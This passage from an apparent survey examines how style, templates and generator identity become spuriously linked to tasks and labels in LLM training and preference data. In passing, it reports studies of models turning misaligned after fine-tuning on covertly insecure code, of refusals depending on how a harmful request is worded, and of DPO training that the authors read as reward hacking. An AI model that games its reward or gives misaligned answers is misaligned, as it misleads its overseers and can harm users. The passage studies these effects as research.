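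The drop is less alarming than it looks because the sentences were neutral, so only the pattern indicated which fact to give. In one published example, the team put Catalonia into the pattern that had meant "what kind of thing is this?" during training, and the model answered "province". They counted this as wrong because the expected answer was "Spain", but "province" is nearly right for the question the pattern had come to stand for. The experiment shows that a model can learn to identify a task from the form of a sentence when nothing else identifies it. It doesn't show that the model would ignore a sentence that stated the task plainly.

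It is also unclear whether the model learned grammar. The disfluent wording has the same sequence of word classes as the training sentences, yet the largest model's accuracy fell to 0.13, even with the fact's own template. A model that relied only on that sequence would have been as accurate as before. Shaib and colleagues suggest that models separate meaning from grammar when a sentence is not fluent.

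The model may have learned the small words in the sentence and their positions, which would be a simpler explanation for its high scores on antonyms. The antonym version of the country sentence says that a place "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. It keeps "is", "to", "a" and "with" from the original, while the disfluent version ("operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under") keeps only "to". The antonym version also barely changes the meaning, since lacking a detachment is much the same as having an association. High scores on antonyms are therefore weak evidence that grammar overrides meaning.

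### Testing the FLAN tasks

The effect shown with synthetic facts might also have occurred with real training data, such as FLAN v2. Each task's examples in FLAN v2 follow a fixed set of question patterns, so the patterns correlate with the tasks. Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B, whose fine-tuning data included the Tülu 3 version of FLAN v2. One of the tasks was Sentiment140, in which the model classifies a tweet as positive, negative or neutral.

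The team could not easily reconstruct which templates the model had seen with which examples, so they inferred it from the model's answers. If the model classified a tweet correctly with a template, they counted that combination as "in-domain", and if it failed, as "cross-domain". They left out tweets that the model got right with every template. Then they tried the other four wordings.

| Wording | Templates that had worked | Templates that had failed |
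|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Antonym | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Disfluent | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Paraphrase | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Sorting templates by whether the model answered correctly would produce a gap even if the model had learned no link between grammar and task. Suppose half the templates are clear and half are confusing, and a model is right 90% of the time with the clear ones and 50% with the confusing ones, whatever task they come from. Clear templates would then account for about 64% of its correct answers but only 17% of its errors. If each synonym version is as clear as its original, the model would score 76% on synonyms of templates that had worked and 57% on synonyms of those that had failed, a gap of 19 points. The observed gap of 37 points is larger, but differences in clarity probably account for some of it. Since the mixture is public, researchers could instead sort the templates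 by whether they appear with that task in the training data.

The scores also fit another explanation, that OLMo-2-7B associates particular words with a task rather than grammar. According to the paper's guide to interpreting such results, a model that associates grammar with a task should score high on the antonym and disfluent wordings when the template is in-domain, because both keep the grammar. A model that associates particular words with a task should score high on the exact and synonym wordings and low on the other two. OLMo-2-7B scored 0.46 on the antonym wording and 0.15 on the disfluent one, which looks more like reliance on words. On E-SNLI, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 0.35 and 0.33, about what guessing among three labels would give.

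The antonym wordings for tweets are also doubtful. One asks "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?", but the team counted the tweet's real label as the correct answer. Adding "not" also makes the question a word longer, so it probably no longer fits the template it was meant to keep.

The team also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. On synonyms in the tweet task, GPT-4o-mini fell from 1.00 with templates that had worked to 0.44 with templates that had failed. GPT-4o fell from 0.69 to 0.36, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 both times. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these models trained on FLAN v2, so Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. The samples also look very small. GPT-4o-mini's scores on this task are all multiples of one eighth for the first group of templates and one ninth for the second, which suggests that each score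 rests on eight or nine answers.

Shaib and colleagues also report that the sentence pattern of a harmful request can affect whether a model refuses it.

They advise varying the sentence patterns within each task. This is sensible whether models pick up grammar or words, because new patterns usually bring new words. A direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of a model on the original FLAN v2 and another on a version with varied patterns, then compare how much each copy's performance drops when the wording changes.

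### Finding features that occur together

Unlike Shaib and colleagues, who started with a suspicion about grammar, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted to find associations that nobody had suspected. Movva and colleagues had used a sparse autoencoder to compare paired answers, but Jiang and colleagues used one to describe any text, including prompts.

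They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, which processes the text without generating any. An existing autoencoder converts the model's internal state at each token into features, about 61,500 of which have a short description, such as "mentions of dogs". A text counts as having a feature if the feature is active anywhere in it, so each text gets tens of thousands of yes-or-no labels.

The next step is to find pairs of features that appear in the same texts more often than chance would predict. The team measures this with normalized pointwise mutual information, or NPMI:

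$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\ln P(i,j)}$$

P(i) and P(j) are the shares of texts with each feature, and P(i, j) is the share with both. The NPMI is 1 if the features always occur together, 0 if they occur together as often as chance predicts, and −1 if they never do. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis, and all the Croatian texts are among those 20. Chance predicts 0.2 texts with both features. The actual number is fifty times that, so the NPMI is 0.85. If 100 texts contained emojis, including all the Croatian ones, chance would predict 1 text with both, and the NPMI would be 0.5. The percentage of Croatian texts that contain emojis would not reflect this difference, because it is 100 in both cases.

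Most high-scoring pairs, such as "dog" and "pet", are uninteresting. The team therefore keeps only pairs whose feature descriptions have little in common. Someone then has to read the texts behind the remaining pairs and decide what each pair means.

### Planted correlations

To check the method, Jiang and colleagues planted 10 artificial texts among 990 ordinary ones from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, research papers and computer code. The planted texts had unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules in slang, or conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. In each case, matching pairs of features appeared on the shortlist.

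For comparison, the team gave the same 1,000 texts to a language model and asked for up to ten correlations. Whether it found the planted ones depended on the order of the texts. In a larger test, they split 10,000 texts, 1% of them planted, into ten batches. The model found the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one.

The autoencoder needs the right features to find the correlations. When the team repeated the test with smaller autoencoders for a 2-billion-parameter model, one with about 65,000 features recovered some of the correlations, with much more noise. One with about 16,000 features recovered none, probably because it often lacked the necessary features, such as one for Croatian. The shortlist also contains pairs unrelated to the planted texts. The researchers could pick out the relevant pairs because they knew what they had planted, but an auditor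 of real data would have to check them all.

### "I hope it is correct"

The team then applied the method to 10,000 examples from the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data to find correlations between features of the prompts and features of the answers. Features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompt correlated with a feature for hope in the answer. This odd correlation came from solutions to maths problems that ended "I hope it is correct." A language model proposed 100 correlations from the same data, but not this one. Many of its proposals were obvious, such as a correlation between requests for translation and translations.

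The phrase comes from the instructions Lambert and colleagues published. To make Persona MATH, they had GPT-4o base each problem on a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, and limit the problem to two sub-problems. They separately instructed GPT-4o to solve the problem step by step and end with the final answer and "I hope it is correct." The fixed ending was probably meant to make the answer easy to find. In one evaluation they set aside during development, they also told models to end with almost the same words, so Tülu 3 had already been trained on the format.

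Persona MATH makes up 16% of the fine-tuning data, and maths problems from all sources make up about 36%. If only Persona MATH answers had this ending, a general feature for maths would have an NPMI of just 0.56 with it, while a feature that picked out exactly the Persona MATH problems would score 1. Narrower triggers than "maths" were therefore worth looking for. Jiang and colleagues searched for further correlations and for differences between subsets of the data, and identified five candidate features of the prompts, including having several parts and describing a character.

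These features usually occur together in the training data because GPT-4o followed the same instruction for every problem. To separate them, the team generated new problems that independently varied the subject, the number of parts and the presence of a character, then gave these problems to Tülu 3. Some problems presented information as a list but asked only one question. Some had a named character, some an unnamed one and some none.

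Tülu 3 had learned the phrase, and prompts that combined several parts with a character triggered it, including when they were programming problems of intermediate difficulty. Programming problems with a single part and no character triggered it less often. The paper plots the rates but doesn't state them, so its text supports only this comparison. Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which comes from the same base model, never used the phrase.

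The programming result is the best evidence that the model learned more than a habit of ending maths solutions with the phrase. It is very unlikely to have learned the phrase from the persona-based programming data, because the instruction for those answers allowed only a Python function. More likely, Tülu 3 learned to associate the phrase with the kind of problem GPT-4o writes when given a persona, and then used it for other problems of that kind.

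The origin of the phrase is much clearer than that of "delve". The exact words appear in the instruction, the answers, and the trained model's output. Retraining without the phrase would complete the proof, but another source for wording this specific is hard to think of. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the developers wanted the model to learn the phrase.

The phrase does little damage in a maths solution, but a reader may mistake "I hope it is correct" for a sign of doubt, when the model produces it because of how the question looks. It could also distort later labels, such as those in the preference data, for which Lambert and colleagues had an AI judge rate answers for honesty, among other things. The judge's guidelines treat phrases such as "I guess" as signs of uncertainty and give a correct but uncertain answer four points, one fewer than a correct and confident one. A judge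 that read the stock phrase as uncertainty would therefore give correct solutions a lower score.

A script could easily delete the stock sentence from every answer in the training data and leave the mathematics intact. Dropping the synthetic problems altogether would do much more harm to the model. When Lambert and colleagues left out all their persona-based data, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 72.8 to 53.6 on a test of precise instruction-following and from 31.5 to 30.1 on a test of competition mathematics.

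### What an auditor has to know beforehand

To use the method of Shaib and colleagues, an auditor must already suspect that sentence patterns matter. The auditor also needs a list of the patterns, several rewordings of each, test questions with known answers, and some knowledge of the model's training data. The test measures whether a change of wording makes the model less accurate. It would not have detected "I hope it is correct", because a polite closing sentence doesn't make an answer wrong.

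Jiang and colleagues could search without labels or a suspected correlation, using only the texts and an autoencoder with suitable features. To shorten the list of pairs, however, they had a language model discard features that describe only grammar, generic formatting or common sentence structure. This step would probably have removed the kind of correlation Shaib and colleagues were looking for, between a task and a part-of-speech template. It might also have removed a blander stock phrase, such as "This completes the solution". "Hope" is a recognisable concept that looks out of place next to mathematics, but that ending might not have stood out.

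A much simpler check, a script that counts closing sentences, would also have found the phrase. If every Persona MATH solution ends as instructed, nearly one in six answers in the whole dataset has the same last sentence, which would rank at or near the top of the count. The count would not show which prompts trigger the phrase, or that the model had also come to use it in programming answers. Finding that out required the feature search, the new problems and access to the trained model.

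## Synthetic and crowd-written text that carries a model's style

Tülu 3 learned to write "I hope it is correct" because someone put those words into an instruction, but most of a model's habits arise without one. A model tends to use the same openings, layouts and answer lengths on every subject. If a pipeline uses one model for maths and another for conversation, each model's habits become correlated with its topic, just as they are correlated with the label in the Olmo 3 preference pairs.

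### How recognisable is a model's writing?

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They collected 11,000 answers from each model, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

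To find out where the signal lies, the team altered the answers and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words masked | 73.1% |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
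| Summarised in one paragraph | 58.1% |

Classifiers can identify most models from word choice alone and, less reliably, from formatting alone. Sun and colleagues conclude from the paraphrases that models also differ in meaning. But a paraphrase keeps the order of the points and the amount of detail, which are arguably matters of style. Each classifier was trained on altered text, so the table shows how much information about which model wrote it remains, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary answers would recognise paraphrases.

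Paraphrasing a synthetic dataset leaves most of the signal in place, and instructions to the generator do little more to remove it. When the team asked four smaller open models for plain text, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%, and a limit of 100 words lowered it to 93%.

Fine-tuning a model on another model's answers also transfers these habits. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

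### When each topic has its own author

The fine-tuning data for the reasoning version of *Olmo 3* show how a generator becomes linked to a topic. QwQ-32B wrote most of the answers to maths problems and requests with precise constraints, while DeepSeek R1 wrote those for general chat and safety. This was practical, since the developers reused an existing maths collection and completed its unfinished answers with QwQ-32B, which had written the others. But a model trained on the mixture could learn one style for maths and another for safety questions. To test this, a classifier like the one Sun and colleagues built could be trained on texts by the two generators, then used to check which generator the finished model's answers resemble on each topic.

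*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes such links as confounding. The curator's decision about how to produce the data is a common cause of both the task that the examples teach and the style in which they are written. Because the two always occur together in the dataset, fine-tuning cannot separate them.

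Their main example is a dataset of insecure code that GPT-4o wrote when told to hide the flaws as a malicious programmer would. Models fine-tuned on it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the dataset's creators presented the insecure code as teaching material. The task was the same in both cases, so the framing must have caused the difference.

To remove an unwanted manner without naming it first, the team assume that it pushes the model's weights in the same direction on every example, while a varied task pushes them in many directions. They fine-tune the model once in the ordinary way and find the largest single direction of change in each weight matrix, given by its top singular vectors u and v. Then they discard that model and start again, subtracting from every gradient g the part that lies along this direction:

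$$g' = g-\langle g,\,uv^{\top}\rangle\,uv^{\top}$$

The term in angle brackets measures how much of g points in this direction. The fine-tuned model keeps whatever the original model already had along the direction, but fine-tuning can't add to it. The team calls the method GRASP.

After ordinary fine-tuning on the insecure code, 4% of a 32-billion-parameter model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. GRASP reduced this to zero, and the model still produced insecure code in 92.3% of the test tasks, compared with 93.9% before.

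A second test used text that people had written. The team took 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral, and fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on them. The probability of a right-leaning answer to political questions unrelated to finance rose from 0.34 to 0.47. With GRASP it rose only to 0.40. The paper also reports that GRASP improved the financial advice, but only relative to ordinary fine-tuning. On a five-point scale for substance, the original model scored 1.69, the ordinary fine-tune 0.77 and the GRASP version 0.99. The team did not train a model on the neutral posts alone, so Reddit text in general may have caused some of the political shift.

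None of the experiments concerned length, formatting or dialect, although the paper lists register among the factors that curation can introduce. The method also doesn't show whether the strongest shared direction is unwanted. In a collection of recipes, that direction might represent the numbered steps. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest inspecting the direction before removing it.

### Changing the strength of the link

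In these datasets, the link between style and task had one fixed strength. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) varied the strength in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*. They trained small language models on facts about invented people, such as where they were born and what they had studied. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about these people and to reply "I don't know" when asked about anyone else.

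In most of their experiments the misleading clue was a surname, but in one it was the wording of the question. Questions about an unknown person's profession used one fixed template with probability ρ and a random template otherwise. Questions about known people always used random templates. The higher ρ was, the more strongly the fixed template correlated with the correct reply, "I don't know".

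As ρ rose, the models answered fewer questions about known people correctly, as expected if the template made them refuse. But they also refused less often when the person was unknown. This is probably because they had learned to refuse in response to the wording instead of the unfamiliar name, and so didn't refuse when the wording changed.

The models and facts were artificial, but a synthetic pipeline could easily create the same link. If a developer generated all the unanswerable questions with one prompt and took the answerable ones from elsewhere, the resulting dataset would be much like this one at a high ρ.

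### A strong model against a weak one

The Olmo 3 pairs, in which the chosen answer always comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, follow a recipe from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). Its premise is that the quality gap between the two answers matters more than the quality of either. In line with this, the Olmo team found that further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's answers made their model worse, but training it to prefer those answers over much poorer ones made it better.

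The recipe needs no judge, which makes it cheap and avoids the formatting preferences of AI judges. The cost is that style predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single yes-or-no feature f does so:

$$\text{Acc}_f=\frac12+\frac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

Here p_c is the share of the chosen model's answers that have the feature, and p_r is the same share for the rejected model. Acc_f is the accuracy of someone who guesses the label from that feature alone and flips a coin when both answers have it or neither does. If the large model uses bold text in 70% of its answers and the small one in 30%, the guesser is right 70% of the time. (The paper assumes that the two models write independently, but the formula holds without this. The share of pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature,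 minus the share in which only the rejected one does, always equals p_c − p_r.)

An overall count can miss a correlation between style and label. Suppose half the prompts are maths and half are chat. The large model uses bold text in 80% of its maths answers and 20% of its chat answers, and the small model does the reverse. Each model uses bold text in half of its answers overall, so bold text doesn't predict the label across the dataset. Within either topic, the presence or absence of bold text predicts the label 80% of the time, and a model in training can identify the topic from the prompt.

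Curci and colleagues started with an existing preference dataset in which an AI judge had compared answers from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the answers with new ones from fixed pairs of models.

| Chosen and rejected | Chosen answer longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B and 0.6B | 81.5% | 524 |
| Gemma 2 27B and 9B | 87.0% | 723 |
| OLMo 2 32B and 1B | 43.8% | −8 |
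| Many models, AI judge | 55.3% | 64 |

The direction of the length bias depends on which models generated the answers. In the data for *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, the chosen answers were generally shorter than the rejected ones, perhaps because the weakest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit.

Pairs of similar length can still differ in formatting. Curci and colleagues trained a classifier on eleven formatting features of maths solutions, such as bold text and boxed answers. For one of the OLMo 2 pairs, it scored a randomly drawn chosen answer higher than a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, which the team picked to show how bad the problem can get, it did so 100% of the time.

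### What the Olmo team controlled

The Olmo developers found the length bias in their own data. Before any correction, the chosen answer was at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of their strong-weak pairs. For pairs labelled by a GPT judge, the corresponding figure was 538 tokens. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the team filtered the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two answers differed by no more than 100 tokens.

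The filter made the model's answers much shorter and lowered its scores on maths tests, but the developers almost always preferred the shorter answers in informal trials. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model that started from the filtered data also performed better than one that started from unfiltered data. The developers suspect that a concise model makes better use of the 8,000 tokens allowed per answer during that training.

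The cap limits the size of the length difference but not its direction, so a dataset in which the chosen answer was always 80 tokens longer would pass. It also leaves the maths, coding and science pairs unchanged, and the developers mention no similar control for bold text or lists in their account of how they built the preference data.

Another of their filters deliberately creates a one-sided difference. For the reasoning version, the team removed pairs whose chosen answer contained another model's identity but didn't filter the rejected answers. An answer in which the model introduces itself as Qwen can therefore appear only on the rejected side. This association is useful because Olmo shouldn't identify itself as Qwen.

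### Does the generator's style do any harm?

Curci and colleagues applied DPO to several small chat models to measure the effect on training. The table gives the average change on seven benchmarks, in percentage points. The second column averages the results for five fixed pairs of models. The third column is for a mix of seven models from those pairs, and the last is for nine models the team ranked by benchmark scores.

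| Model trained | Many models, AI judge | One fixed pair | Seven models mixed | Nine models mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

Fixed pairs helped far less than judged data in most cases. Yet during training, the models learned to separate chosen from rejected answers about 27% more easily in the fixed-pair data. The team interpret this as reward hacking, with the models learning to recognise the generator instead of the better answer. That is plausible, but the difference could also arise because a judge makes inconsistent choices, and noisy labels are harder to fit whatever the model relies on. Changing the style features directly would have settled the matter, but the team didn't do this.

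The mixtures are an indirect test, assuming that more generators should make any one habit less useful. The seven-model mixture is the fairer comparison because it uses models from the fixed pairs, and its gains over a fixed pair were under 0.4 points. The nine-model mixture did better for three of the four models, but it also included new generators and had different gaps in quality.

Both mixtures also allowed a model to predict every label by recognising the generators. In the seven-model version, each generator appeared only on the chosen side or only on the rejected side. In the nine-model version, the three middle models appeared on both sides, but every pair also contained a top model, which was always chosen, or a bottom model, which was always rejected. Mixing made the labels harder to predict this way, since a model had to recognise several styles instead of one, but Sun and colleagues'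 results suggest that models can readily learn to do so.

The Olmo team had more success with strong-weak pairs. In a development version of their 7-billion-parameter model, these pairs alone raised the benchmark average from 51.9 to 57.6, about the same as their best judged data (57.4). Combining the two raised it to 60.4. The studies used different models, prompts and benchmarks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. In both, strong-weak pairs did poorly on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following. The Olmo model's score fell from 83.2 to 78.6 with these pairs alone but was 83.0 with the combination. Curci and colleagues also found their largest shortfall on IFEval, where judged data raised scores by 3 to 14 points and fixed pairs by less than 3 on average.

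Taking both answers from the same model and letting a judge or an answer key pick the better one would remove the generator's style more directly. Sun and colleagues could barely distinguish answers that one model had produced under different sampling settings. Their accuracy was at most 59.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Correct answers might still be longer than incorrect ones, but the label would no longer depend on which source produced the text.

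### Human data written by a model

Text bought from crowd workers may not have been written by people. For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They received 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers around 1 June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release.

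General-purpose detectors worked badly on such texts. GPTZero, for example, detected only six of ten summaries that the researchers had made with ChatGPT. They therefore trained their own detector on the same task, using 128 summaries that crowd workers had written for a 2019 study and 320 that ChatGPT had written from the workers' instructions. It correctly classified 99% of held-out summaries and 97% of summaries of abstracts that were not in its training data. The detector works because the model's style is easy to recognise, which is also why synthetic data cause trouble.

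The detector gave 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) a probability of machine authorship above 50%, and 15 (33%) a probability above 98%. These two figures give the published estimate that 33–46% of workers used a language model. The sample is small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 31% to 61% for the first figure and 20% to 45% for the second, and they don't account for the detector's errors.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes and pasting as a check. The detector classified as human all five summaries that workers typed without pasting anything. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since a detector that wrongly flagged a third of human summaries would still classify all five correctly about 13% of the time. The pasted summaries are more informative. Many workers pasted passages from the abstract itself, so pasting alone doesn't show that they used a chatbot. But 13 of the pasted summaries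 shared less than a tenth of their text with the abstract, so the rest of their text must have come from somewhere else. The detector flagged ten of these 13.

The figure is now a poor guide to how common the practice is. Many more people use chatbots than in 2023, and chatbots' writing styles are more varied, so a detector trained on one model's summaries would probably miss many written by other models. Veselovsky and colleagues also acknowledge that summarising is unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot. The instructions asked for high-quality work but didn't mention chatbots, so we can't tell from the study how many workers would have broken a rule against using them.

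Blocking pasting would slow cheating, but workers could still retype a chatbot's answer. The block would also hinder people who paste for other reasons. In this study, 26 of the 41 summaries that involved pasting looked human under the stricter threshold.

Crowd workers have more to gain from using a chatbot on a long, tedious task than on one that asks for a two-line personal opinion. If they act on that incentive, a dataset sold as human-written would contain a chatbot's style mainly in its summaries and long explanations, and a model trained on it could learn to associate that style with those tasks.

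## Automatic discovery of style preferences in seven datasets

An auditor can find out how the answers in a preference dataset differ, and which differences correlate with the label, without knowing who really wrote the dataset. Movva and colleagues automated this search and ran it on seven public datasets: Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, PRISM, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, the Tulu 3 preference data and a collection of Reddit comments. In the Reddit data, unlike the rest, people wrote the answers and upvotes serve as the label. The team removed non-English conversations. They also removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems, because correctness might decide those choices and their method can't detect it.

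### From two answers to 32 features

The method starts by turning each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's captures how the two differ, but in a form that people can't read.

A sparse autoencoder then represents this difference with 32 features, of which about four are nonzero for a typical pair. It learns to rebuild the original difference from those few values, which works best when each feature stands for a contrast that recurs in many pairs. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of the trait, so a positive value on an emoji feature means that answer A has more emojis. Each dataset has its own autoencoder. Jiang and colleagues needed tens of thousands of features to describe whole texts, but two answers to the same prompt differ in far fewer ways, and Movva and colleagues found that larger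 autoencoders mostly added near-duplicate features.

The features have no names at first, so GPT-5 reads five pairs with high values of a feature and describes what sets answer A apart. It repeats this with other examples to produce five candidate descriptions. A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and marks which answer fits each description better. The team keeps the description whose marks correlate best with the feature's values. They call this correlation "fidelity" and drop the feature if its fidelity could be due to chance. On average, about 20 of the 32 features remain.

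The threshold is low, since a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs. The average correlation over all features is 0.33. A name like "uses informal language" is therefore a rough guide to what the feature responds to, and the team advises reading some of the pairs before relying on it.

### Reading a coefficient

The last step tests whether each feature predicts the label. For feature j, the team fits a logistic regression:

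$$\Pr(y=1)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

Here y is 1 if the annotator chose answer A, z_j is the feature's value, and ℓ is the difference in word count, with z_j and ℓ both in standard deviations. The function σ turns the sum into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The length term is included so that the effect of longer answers isn't attributed to a feature merely correlated with length.

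In Community Alignment, the feature for prose instead of a list has a coefficient of −0.37, averaged over annotators. Since e^−0.37 is 0.69, moving an answer one standard deviation toward prose multiplies its odds of winning by 0.69, which lowers an even chance to 41%. (This factor applies to the odds, not to the "log-odds" as written in the paper.)

The paper's tables use a different measure, the difference in answer A's win rate between pairs in which A has the feature and pairs in which B has it, at equal length. For prose in Community Alignment, the difference is −48 percentage points. Because the team shuffled the order of the answers, this means that when prose is compared with lists, prose wins about 26% of the time and lists win about 74%. Similarly, a difference of +19 points means a win rate of about 60%.

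The −48 looks much larger than a fall from 50% to 41% because the prose feature is zero in 84% of pairs. In the remaining pairs, its value is typically about 2.5 standard deviations from zero, so a coefficient of −0.37 would give a difference of roughly 43 points.

### What a dataset can measure

Only the regression uses the labels. The features alone show a dataset's measurable preferences, which is Movva and colleagues' term for the ways its paired answers differ. Its expressed preferences are the features that also predict the label. An auditor can therefore check the measurable preferences before paying anyone to label the pairs.

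The style preferences that can be measured in a dataset depend largely on how its answers were sampled. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes how participants first compared answers from up to four of 21 models, then continued with the model they had rated highest. From then on, both answers came from that model. These later answers were more similar in style and content and received closer ratings. The developers had also told every model to stay within 50 words so that length would not influence the ratings. This limit leaves little room for headings or long lists, so PRISM is poorly suited to studying formatting preferences.

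Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast with Community Alignment to this difference in sampling. One Llama model wrote all the answers in that dataset, and the pairs differ more in subject matter than in tone or willingness to answer.

But the prompts also differed. PRISM participants held some conversations on deliberately controversial subjects, where some models refuse to answer. Community Alignment included prewritten prompts on topics such as travel and writing, and its developers excluded politics from them. Some of the contrast in tone and refusals may therefore come from the prompts.

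Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, ran a cleaner comparison, though for values instead of style. They kept PRISM's prompts, varied only the source of the answers, and had GPT-4o choose the answer with more traditional values. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on each version, with fine-tuning followed by DPO. When one model had written the answers independently, the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original model's in 49% of comparisons, so it had not learned the preference. The figure was 56% with answers from PRISM's 21 models, and 81% when one model was asked to write answers with diverse values. Using many models therefore doesn't guarantee that the answers will vary on a given trait. No one has run the same test for formality or formatting.

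### Formatting and tone in the seven datasets

The table shows one style feature from each dataset. The third column is the difference in win rate in percentage points, and the last is the share of pairs in which the feature is nonzero.

| Dataset | Feature | Difference | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Markdown headings, lists and bold | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Prose, not lists | −48 | 16% |
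| Tulu 3 | No Markdown | −13 | 13% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Prose without numbered lists | −12 | 7% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 | 10% |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity | +14 | 11% |

Formatted answers win more often in the first four datasets, including Tulu 3, where an AI judge supplied the labels. The effect is largest in Community Alignment, although a single model wrote its answers and Movva and colleagues call its style relatively consistent. Only a sixth of its pairs differed in layout, but in those pairs layout strongly affected which answer won.

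Some of that effect may come from how the dataset was made. In the first turn of each conversation, one of the four answers was an ordinary Llama answer, generated without the request for diverse values. The other three sometimes brought in values unrelated to the question. For example, one answer to a request for elegant outfits for a formal event recommended renting or buying second-hand for the sake of the environment. In a separate survey with similar sets of answers, Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that people picked the ordinary answer 35% to 61% of the time, depending on the country, compared with 25% by chance. If the ordinary answers also used more lists, people would prefer lists partly because the advice in them was more relevant. Repeating the analysis on later turns only, where all four answers came from the same instruction, would test this.

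Annotators also disagreed more than the average suggests. When Movva and colleagues let the coefficient for prose vary by annotator, its standard deviation was 0.42 around the mean of −0.37, far larger than for any other feature. They estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. The preference also varied with age, gender and education, so a pool with different demographics could produce a different average. Adjusting only this coefficient to each annotator, using up to 16 of their conversations, slightly improved predictions of their other choices.

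The findings on tone are harder to interpret because the features combine tone with content. PRISM's "neutral, formal tone" feature also includes avoiding inflammatory language, which depends on what an answer says about abortion or religion as much as on its register. Another PRISM feature, a neutral and informational tone that avoids personal opinions, has a difference of −8 points. PRISM's annotators seem to have wanted balance without evasion, which is different from preferring formal English.

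To compare datasets directly, the team used GPT-5 mini to check for the same 12 features in 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations or emojis. In PRISM, this feature had the largest effect of all, but it made an answer less likely to be preferred. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF.

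### Mixing datasets that disagree

Developers often train on several of these datasets at once. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one public mixture, RLHFlow. The mixture's roughly 800,000 pairs include 115,396 from HH-RLHF and 93,301 from Reddit, so a model trained on it learns from people with opposite preferences about jokes.

Suppose a mixture has 1,000 pairs from a forum, where the informal answer wins 60% of the time, and 1,000 from paid annotators, where it wins 40%. Informal answers then win half the time overall, so a reward model that can't tell the two sources apart learns no preference, which suits neither group. If the forum supplied three quarters of the pairs, informal answers would win 55% of the time, and the model would learn to favor them only because the forum's dataset was larger.

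A reward model that can tell the sources apart may learn both preferences. The prompt often reveals the source, because Reddit posts don't read like questions to a chatbot. The model could then score informal answers about 0.4 points higher after a forum-style prompt and about 0.4 points lower after a chatbot-style one. A disagreement between two groups of annotators would become a link between how a question is worded and how formal the answer is, so someone who writes casually about a serious problem might get a joke in reply.

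Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or have unexpected effects, but they didn't test this by training a model on a mixture. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) reports that DPO worked much worse as the conflicts in a dataset increased. Those conflicts were between different aspects of quality, so the result supports the general worry but provides little evidence about style.

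### How much the features explain

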